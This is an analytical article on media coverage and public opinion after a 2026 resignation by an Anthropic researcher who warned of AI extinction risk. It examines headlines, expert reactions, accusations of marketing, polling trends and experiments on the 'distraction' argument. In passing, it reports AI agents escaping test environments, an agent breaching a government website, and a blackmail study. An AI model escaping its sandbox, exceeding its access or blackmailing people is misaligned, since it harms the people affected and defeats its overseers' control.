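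Some headlines also got Coxon's timeline wrong. His warning referred to the end of the decade, which was at most a little over four years away. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) extended this to ten years and also misstated his job, since he had worked on training, not safety. The ten-year figure probably came from Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader who had backed Coxon with an estimate for the next decade. On the British left, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) put the longer period in quotation marks. Both headlines made Coxon's warning less urgent than it was. Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, erred in the other direction by presenting Hubinger's estimate of a danger as a threat.

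Coxon reached a large audience through television. He appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper, on PBS, and on Fox News, where he called AI "possibly the most dangerous technology that humanity has ever created". He had a Wikipedia article within a day. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. By September 27, experts were debating whether such claims should be believed in CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, a question that was mostly missing from the first reports.

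The OECD's catalogue of AI harms includes the resignation. Its entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has an AI-written summary and labels the resignation an "incident or hazard". No AI system had done anything in this case, so anyone who counts such entries to measure how dangerous AI has become will partly be counting news about people's fears.

### Why this warning spread further than earlier ones

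Employees had left AI companies with warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the reach of three resignation posts:

| Who resigned | When | Best-known words | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
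| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | "Gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Part of the difference in reach may be due to what each man wrote. Leike's best-known line was about priorities inside a company. Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises, and Gizmodo noted that he cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". Coxon told readers plainly that they might die, and roughly when. Lichtenberg, though, calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, and paddo writes that all three gave the same warning.

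According to paddo, the thread went viral because Coxon's colleagues confirmed it, which turned one person's claim into a disclosure. Hubinger's reply drew 37.2 million views, six times as many as Leike's resignation. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also researchers at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Their support must have helped, but Hubinger replied within hours, so nobody can tell how widely the thread would have spread without his reply.

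Coxon's own explanation, in an interview with *Wired*, was "basically a question of timing". He pointed to the summer's incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. Lichtenberg adds public anger about data centres, the large buildings that house AI systems and use a lot of electricity. American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. On this account, Coxon reached people who already distrusted the industry. The only evidence for this is that the anger and the attention to Coxon came at about the same time. People can object to higher electricity bills without thinking about extinction, and Lichtenberg does not show that opponents of data centres were the people sharing the thread.

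A letter from July 2026 helps test these explanations. More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* puts the number at roughly 1,400. The letter came after the escape of OpenAI's models and months after opinion had turned against data centres, and it had far more senior support than Coxon did at first. Yet it didn't set off anything like the political response that followed Coxon's resignation.

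So those conditions may have been necessary but were not sufficient. More incidents had come to light by September, so Coxon's explanation may still be partly right. It may also matter that the letter didn't involve one person giving up a job, and that "deliberately pacing" is a much duller phrase than "gambling with our lives".

### Cascades

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A belief seems more plausible to people the more often they hear it. When one person voices a fear, others find it easier to imagine, and some of them repeat it to still more people. News reports routinely included Coxon's view count, which gave readers another reason to think his warning important and helped raise the count.

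A related mechanism, the information cascade, affects even people who reason carefully. In an invented example, a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hunch about it with a two-in-three chance of being right. People speak in turn and can hear everyone before them. The first two have a hunch that the claim is true, and say so. The third has a hunch that it is false, but with two hunches against one, the claim is more likely to be true, so the third person agrees. Everyone afterwards does the same, whatever their own hunches.

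The first two people are both right four times in nine and both wrong once in nine, so when they agree, they are wrong one time in five. After a thousand more endorsements, the chance of error is still one in five, because nobody after the second person added any information. If those thousand people had reported their own hunches independently, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

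The size of a cascade therefore doesn't show whether the original claim is true. Under Kuran and Sunstein's theory, a correct warning can spread in the same way as a false one. Coxon's 169 million views make him neither more nor less credible than Sharma or Hinton, and a critic who calls the episode a panic has described how people reacted without addressing the claim.

Hubinger and Marks had their own knowledge of what Anthropic's staff believe, so their support is good evidence for what Coxon wrote about those beliefs in the thread. It is weaker evidence that the beliefs are correct, since people who work together tend to have heard the same arguments.

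### How other experts replied

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is over twice the median that AI researchers gave in 2023 for a broader outcome over a century. He added that he thought "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The Daily Wire, a conservative site that attacked the affair, quoted this qualification, but The Next Web's much more sympathetic round-up of reactions left it out.

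Coverage also dropped a qualification from a warning by Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and was about to join the board of its non-profit foundation. Axios quoted him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and adding: "If that happens then most people could die." Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) gives the last words without either "if", although the sentence before them does mention a risk of losing control. Semafor also reported that Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to turn out safe, which is useful background because a warning from somebody who has changed his mind is more informative than one from somebody who has always been pessimistic.

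Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton regards all such numbers as guesses, so his agreement does little to support this one. Viewers would have learned more if she had asked where the 10% came from.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the day before, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He told CBS the same weekend that the industry had "lied" for too long about the risks, a remark that CBS News used in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

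Amodei and Coxon agreed on less than these quotations suggest. Coxon had raised the possibility of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" and objected to private companies making such decisions alone. As paddo points out, Amodei's essay specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and under his plan Anthropic would go on setting its own speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the AI industry should police itself. A headline saying that Amodei agreed with Coxon would therefore mislead readers about the remedy, even though the two men did agree about the danger.

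Marcus wrote the best-known rebuttal. He accepted that superintelligence will probably exist one day and that cyberattacks and disinformation are already serious risks. But he argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would need some way of killing everyone, and that he had never seen anyone explain this step convincingly. Coxon had not tried to explain it, and Marcus thought the most popular attempt, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was weakest at this point.

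It is fair to ask for a mechanism, and few of the September reports did. But Marcus's argument has two limits. The lack of a scenario is only modest reassurance when the system is assumed to be better at planning than the people trying to imagine its plans. People could also lose control of their future permanently without all being killed. Marcus's title, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, answers a stronger claim than the one in the thread, which said "could".

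Other experts doubted that the danger was close. Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela told journalists at a briefing that there was "no basis for claiming that we are on the brink of an existential risk", according to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). But he was worried about cybersecurity and the lack of regulation, and compared AI companies to car makers who think only about engine power.

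The most frightening statements of September came from people who build or study AI, and the Associated Press softened one of them. The usual complaint that reporters exaggerate experts' sober assessments therefore does not fit this episode well. But Coxon's most prominent supporters came largely from the labs and from safety research, where estimates of the risk are higher than in the rest of the field.

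### Journalists' own criticism

Some of the sharpest doubts came from reporters. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon offered no screenshots, emails or specific examples of negligence, and so was more likely to cause anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed no private information about their practices.

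Krietzberg's point also applies to some of the coverage. Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in the headline of the interview in which he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. The word normally implies that someone has exposed wrongdoing, so readers could reasonably have assumed that he had.

The demand for documents is stronger against Coxon's claim that executives admit to more fear in private than in public, which messages or dated examples could have supported, than against his forecasts, which no document could prove. Forlini also complained that Coxon did not say what anyone outside the labs should do. That is a little unfair, since the thread floated a temporary ban. Forlini still thought the post had value, because other researchers might now find it easier to speak.

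Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, criticised reporters for the opposite failing, too much deference. He found "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from, and thought most coverage reflected an assumption that the people making the technology must know best. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan's (2026) media column for *The Irish Times*, carried the summary that coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Nobody has the answers on extinction yet, but reporters should tell readers which of Coxon's claims can be checked.

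### Attacks on Coxon and the political response

The Daily Wire called the resignation "an op", meaning a staged operation to win regulation that would favour Anthropic. Its evidence was that the *Journal* had the story in advance and that officers of three AI policy groups shared the thread within 15 minutes. It added that these groups or their affiliates had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic.

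The *Journal* exclusive shows that Coxon prepared his announcement, but as paddo notes, this is an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message would arrange. The quick reposts may mean that campaigners knew beforehand, but people who follow AI policy for a living could also have seen the *Journal* article, which had been online for 18 minutes. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with any third party. The grants show that a wealthy investor funds advocacy about AI risk, which reporters ought to mention when they quote those groups, but they are not evidence that Anthropic planned a thread accusing it of gambling with people's lives.

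The Daily Wire also called Coxon an entry-level employee, and it called him a "political operative" because his photograph had appeared on the website of a British group called Newspeak. Marcus, who disagreed with Coxon about extinction, defended him, writing that it was absurd to call someone entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI and that a thread portraying him as a Democratic operative had no real evidence behind it. None of these attacks affects the part of the story that Coxon's colleagues confirmed under their own names.

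Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been drafting it. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The American reaction was bipartisan, as Lichtenberg says, but by a count that The Daily Wire cited, 19 of the 22 governors and members of Congress who responded with calls to regulate AI were Democrats.

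The Trump administration's response was less favorable. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and described the thread as a collection of existing fears "in one well-written tweet". His department was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had attacked the blackmail study, wanted Anthropic's public share sale paused until the claims had been investigated.

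### Are warnings of doom a form of marketing?

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but many people did not believe him. The simplest suspicion was that he or Anthropic stood to gain. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". However, he still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he could benefit if frightening talk raises the value of the whole industry. Losing the Anthropic shares therefore weakens the charge of self-interest but does not rule it out.

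Accusations about Anthropic's motives are hard to test because they fit almost any set of facts. Karpf cited Anthropic's lead in the AI race as a reason to be cautious about Amodei's plan, while The Daily Wire thought Anthropic wanted regulation because it was losing.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, makes a better argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He holds that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker's motives. Investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe that it is very powerful, and a technology that could end civilisation, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, so his argument gives no reason to think they are small.

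The evidence on whether such warnings attract money is mixed. Marcus says investors "toss in billions more" each time someone predicts the end of humanity, but investment in AI has grown for many reasons. Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular", and in September the warnings led to calls for a pause, a ban and a halt to Anthropic's share sale. Warnings may impress investors with a company's power while alarming voters and regulators, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

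Beyond the charge of advertising, Ball argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and by a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves. On this view, their sincerity does not matter, and reporters who argue over whether the risk is 1% or 10% have already accepted the industry's framing. This is a sound reason to bring more kinds of expertise into the coverage, but the industry's account of the danger could serve its interests and still be true.

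Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. Giving up six weeks in a race this close is better evidence of sincerity than words, and it counts against the idea that the company's talk of danger is only a sales pitch. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose head had been among the first to share Coxon's thread, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

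## What opinion polls show about fear of extinction

We can't tell from the view count on Coxon's thread how many people believed the warning. Polls can show whether opinion has changed, but only if pollsters repeat the same question. Our World in Data, a research website, notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover a single point in time and that comparable figures over many years are rare.

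### One question, asked since 2023

The polling company YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction, asking Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race". The figures below come from YouGov (2023) and YouGov for April 2023; YouGov (2023) for November 2023; Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* for late 2024; YouGov (2025) for 2025; and YouGov (2026) for spring 2026.

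| Dates | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. For the difference between two polls of that size, the margins combine to √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points, so a smaller change may be due to chance. This is only a rough guide, because YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up for it. By this standard, the share of Americans who feared extinction really did fall in 2024 and recover afterwards. The first and last figures are indistinguishable, even though AI became far more capable and far more prominent in the news over those three years.

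The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025, which spans the blackmail story of May, is weak evidence that the coverage increased fear. Six points is barely more than chance could produce, and Americans had been growing more negative about AI since before the story. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June.

YouGov checked early on whether the order of its questions had produced the 46%. In the first poll, people had just read a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, YouGov moved that question later, began by asking about the end of humanity in general, and let people answer that AI could not possibly cause it. One in ten chose that answer, but 46% were again concerned.

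The total stayed stable, but the age groups changed. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. By spring 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. Each group contained at most a few hundred people, but the shifts are large. Yet the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). A poll showing that people dislike AI is therefore poor evidence that they fear it will cause human extinction.

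### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023 Americans on the left and right were about equally worried that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on another YouGov survey, shows the same early agreement, with 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans saying AI could someday threaten humanity's existence.

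It is unclear when the gap opened. Between February 18 and March 1, 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, when the question named AI, the figures were 52% and 48%, a 4-point difference that chance could easily produce in groups of 300 to 400 people. These polls compare parties rather than ideologies, as the September figures do. Many Democrats call themselves moderates, so the gap between liberals and conservatives is often wider than the gap between parties.

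The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. A Politico poll in September asked how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a "moderate" chance, as did 60% of Donald Trump's voters. In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points.

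Liberals account for nearly all of the change since 2023. Conservatives did not become less worried, even though President Trump has opposed slowing AI development. Liberals may have changed their views because they came to distrust the companies that build AI. In spring 2026, 54% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were very concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, a much wider gap than the one on extinction. This explanation is a guess, since the polls measured what people feared, not why they had changed their minds.

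However, AI has not become a typical partisan issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults held that view. Concern about the pace was bipartisan, and few people thought either party would handle AI better.

### Why 27%, 53% and 73% are not a trend

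Three polls in less than a year seem to show large swings in public fear. In October 2025, a Yahoo and YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, according to Android Central. In early June, a poll by the magazine The Argument found that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by the end of September, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

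These figures differ mainly because the poll questions were about different things. Read in order, the figures suggest that fear halved over the winter and then almost tripled over the summer. The halving almost certainly didn't happen, because YouGov asked the same question in June 2025 and the following spring and got 43% and then 45%.

| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
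| YouGov | April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" is at least somewhat likely | 53% |
| The Argument | May 29 – June 3, 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

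(Landymore rounds the Politico figure to two-thirds, while Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives it as 63%.)

Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023. She can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, because a 5% chance of everybody dying deserves some concern. She would tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. Her answer to Politico would depend on whether she considers 5% "moderate". The same estimate therefore puts her among the 73% but not the 27%.

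"Could potentially threaten" is an especially easy phrase to agree with because it requires only that a danger be possible. Quinnipiac's 73% is close to the share of voters who told YouGov in August 2023 that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. Comparing only those two polls would suggest that nothing had changed in three years. The Argument polled registered voters, while the others mostly polled adults in general, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

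Adding a condition to a question can also raise the share of people who agree. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards could agree and still feel safe. "Significant harm" also includes harms far less severe than extinction.

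The wording of a poll question does not always change the results much. In April 2023 YouGov gave each of three randomly chosen groups a different version of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support for a pause was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included the fears of the technology leaders who had called for the pause, and 60% when it included both those fears and the critics' reply.

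The answer options seem to matter more. In September 2026 Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development. 30% of people wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, but some of them might well have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

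### Before and after September 2026

Pollsters can tell whether the September news frightened people only if they asked the same question before and after it. Quinnipiac asked Americans both times whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% thought it would (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and in late September 53% did, which is effectively no change. The large rise came earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March.

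That result does not rule out an effect on fear of extinction, because a person could take Coxon's warning seriously and still expect AI to be useful at work next week. YouGov described American concerns as "rising quickly" based on its poll of September 18 to 21. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported a rise in Britain after that week's warnings. But worry about "the impact of AI" includes worry about jobs and other things, so the British rise is only indirect evidence about fear of extinction.

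The change among American liberals does not clearly show the effect of the September news either, because it covers the whole period since 2023 and some of it may have happened before the summer. The Politico and CBS polls came out within ten days of Coxon's resignation, but each provides only a single reading taken after the event. CBS found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but without a comparable figure from August, it is impossible to tell how much of that worry was new.

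Even a clear rise between August and late September would be hard to attribute to Coxon's thread. In those weeks the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump argued against one, and OpenAI disclosed more cases of agents misbehaving, including the Medicare breach. Candidates were also arguing over data centres ahead of the midterm elections. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could mean Coxon's posts, the incidents or both. People who became more worried because an AI agent had broken into a government website were responding to a real event, and it would be wrong to attribute their answers to media hype.

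### How much the fear matters to people

Many people who think AI will probably end humanity do not treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues. While 27% thought extinction likely, 25% thought so and left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought so and included it. So roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these last figures imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on how voters ranked AI.

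Other dangers from AI worry people more. In spring 2026, YouGov asked about 15 possible results of AI as well as extinction. These are some of the answers:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
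| Reinforcement of society's biases | 37% |
| The end of the human race | 18% |

Bias drew the least concern of the 15 issues, but twice as many people were very concerned about it as about extinction. AI researchers, too, worried more about false information than about extinction. These results don't show that alarming news has distorted the public's sense of which AI dangers matter most.

The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A third is still a large share for a danger that had few real examples before 2026. The two concerns overlap, since someone who fears extinction may expect a terrorist using AI to cause it.

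*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought the US government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same proportion wanted it to protect workers. This does not contradict the 6% in The Argument's poll, because AP-NORC's respondents could call several aims important, while The Argument's had to choose two issues from all of politics.

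### Is the fear a settled belief?

Some people evidently express concern about almost any disaster a pollster names, which is a good reason to be careful with all of these numbers. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about nine possible causes of extinction, one in ten were concerned about all nine, and 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. AI came fifth, well behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each worried 66%.

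Naming a cause also seems to make people more worried. Before the survey mentioned any causes, 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race, fewer than were later concerned about AI, which is only one possible cause. AI researchers' answers were inconsistent in the same way, so the inconsistency doesn't show that the public is unusually confused.

Poll results can also shift without any change in the question. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, days after the open letter, 69% supported a six-month pause. About a week later, support was 61% among people who saw identical wording. The second survey had a different question order and a much smaller sample, so the drop may not be a real change of opinion, but a firmly held view should not depend much on either. Many people also have no view. In spring 2026, 18% of Americans were not sure how concerned they were about extinction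 from AI, up from 13% three years earlier.

Polls have found more fear of extinction among people who are familiar with AI, which suggests that the fear does not come only from ignorance. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Young people were the most worried at the time and may also have used AI the most, which could explain part of the gap. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of everyone surveyed, though people's own claims to know a lot are weak evidence that they do.

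Some people expect both great benefits and great harm from AI. In the Yahoo and YouGov poll, 60% thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 13% must have thought both likely. These views can be consistent, because AI could cure cancer years before it became dangerous. Some AI researchers hold much the same pair of views.

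The Argument's own staff thought that opinion was still forming. Its director of political data, Lakshya Jain, compared AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that Americans opposed the change, but not how badly Republicans would suffer politically from it. Similarly, voters who regard the danger from AI as theoretical could very quickly make it a priority if AI caused visible harm. Stated fear of extinction may therefore be a poor guide to how people vote now, but a better guide to how they would react in a crisis.

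### Headlines about the polls

Some headlines misreported these polls, as others had misreported the blackmail test. Futurism's claim that most Americans are "now terrified" is the clearest case. Politico had asked how likely a catastrophe was, and people can see a moderate chance of one without being terrified. When YouGov asked about feelings in the spring, 23% of Americans said advances in AI made them feel scared, while 54% felt cautious. The word "now" also implies a change, which one poll cannot show.

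Landymore's article under that headline reports the figures accurately but draws too strong a conclusion from them. Only 26% of people thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, and Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". But people can reject that explanation and still distrust the leaders. In Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people apparently share these leaders' fear without trusting them.

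Android Central reported the Yahoo and YouGov poll under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, which changed "somewhat likely" to "will". The Argument's headline understated voters' fear by using "could", since the voters surveyed had called extinction likely. It also exaggerated their indifference with "don't care", when they had only left AI out of their top two issues. A voter who put the cost of living and health care first might still care a great deal about AI.

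All of them could have used more careful wording. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers the same Politico poll as Futurism's article, and its headline is just as short but matches the question respondents answered. However, the line beneath the headline said that two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk", when that group also included everyone who thought the risk was higher, such as the 17% who called it "almost certain". A reader who relied on that line would have underestimated how worried some Americans were.

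## Experiments on whether coverage changes beliefs

A poll can show that people who read a lot about dangerous AI are more afraid of it without showing that the reading frightened them. Worried people may seek out alarming stories, or a real event may increase both coverage and fear. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning news items to readers. The groups then start out alike on average, in their politics and existing fears and in traits nobody thought to measure. If one group is more afraid afterwards, either the item or chance caused the difference, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would normally produce.

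### The distraction argument

The largest experiment of this kind tests a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued much the same in *Scientific American* that year. The worry is older than ChatGPT. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell but not necessarily about the greatest risk.

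Ball revived the argument in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He listed fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images among the dangers that urgently need laws. He also cited Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks claims about extinction may create a convenient smokescreen for real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weak steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In one version, some critics say that this talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then causes the distraction. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and more investment does not necessarily make anyone care less about biased software. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they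 oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

### Testing it on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the argument, the effect on readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

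Participants in three groups saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were about immediate harms, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded. As a result, the experiment did not test tabloid-style headlines.

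Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated what AI would cause or "be capable of causing", which mixes two questions. The second experiment instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third used all three measures. These are the effects of reading the headlines about existential risk:

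| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
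| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and anyone who runs that many tests will find some effects by luck.

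The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If these stories distracted readers from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. That drop, of 0.42 points, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

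The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The third experiment's estimate for impact has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, so a small distracting effect is still possible. In the results, Hoes and Gilardi more accurately write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

A blog post about the result, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

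### Newsrooms and parliaments

The experiment cannot settle whether talk of extinction distracts institutions. A reader can rate every danger as severe, but a newspaper has only one lead story a day and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. To find out, researchers would have to check whether hearings, grants or articles about present harms became rarer when extinction was in the news. Until late 2024, existential risk appeared in only 7% of articles about AI's harms, so it can't have displaced much coverage in that period, though it could have displaced more in September 2026.

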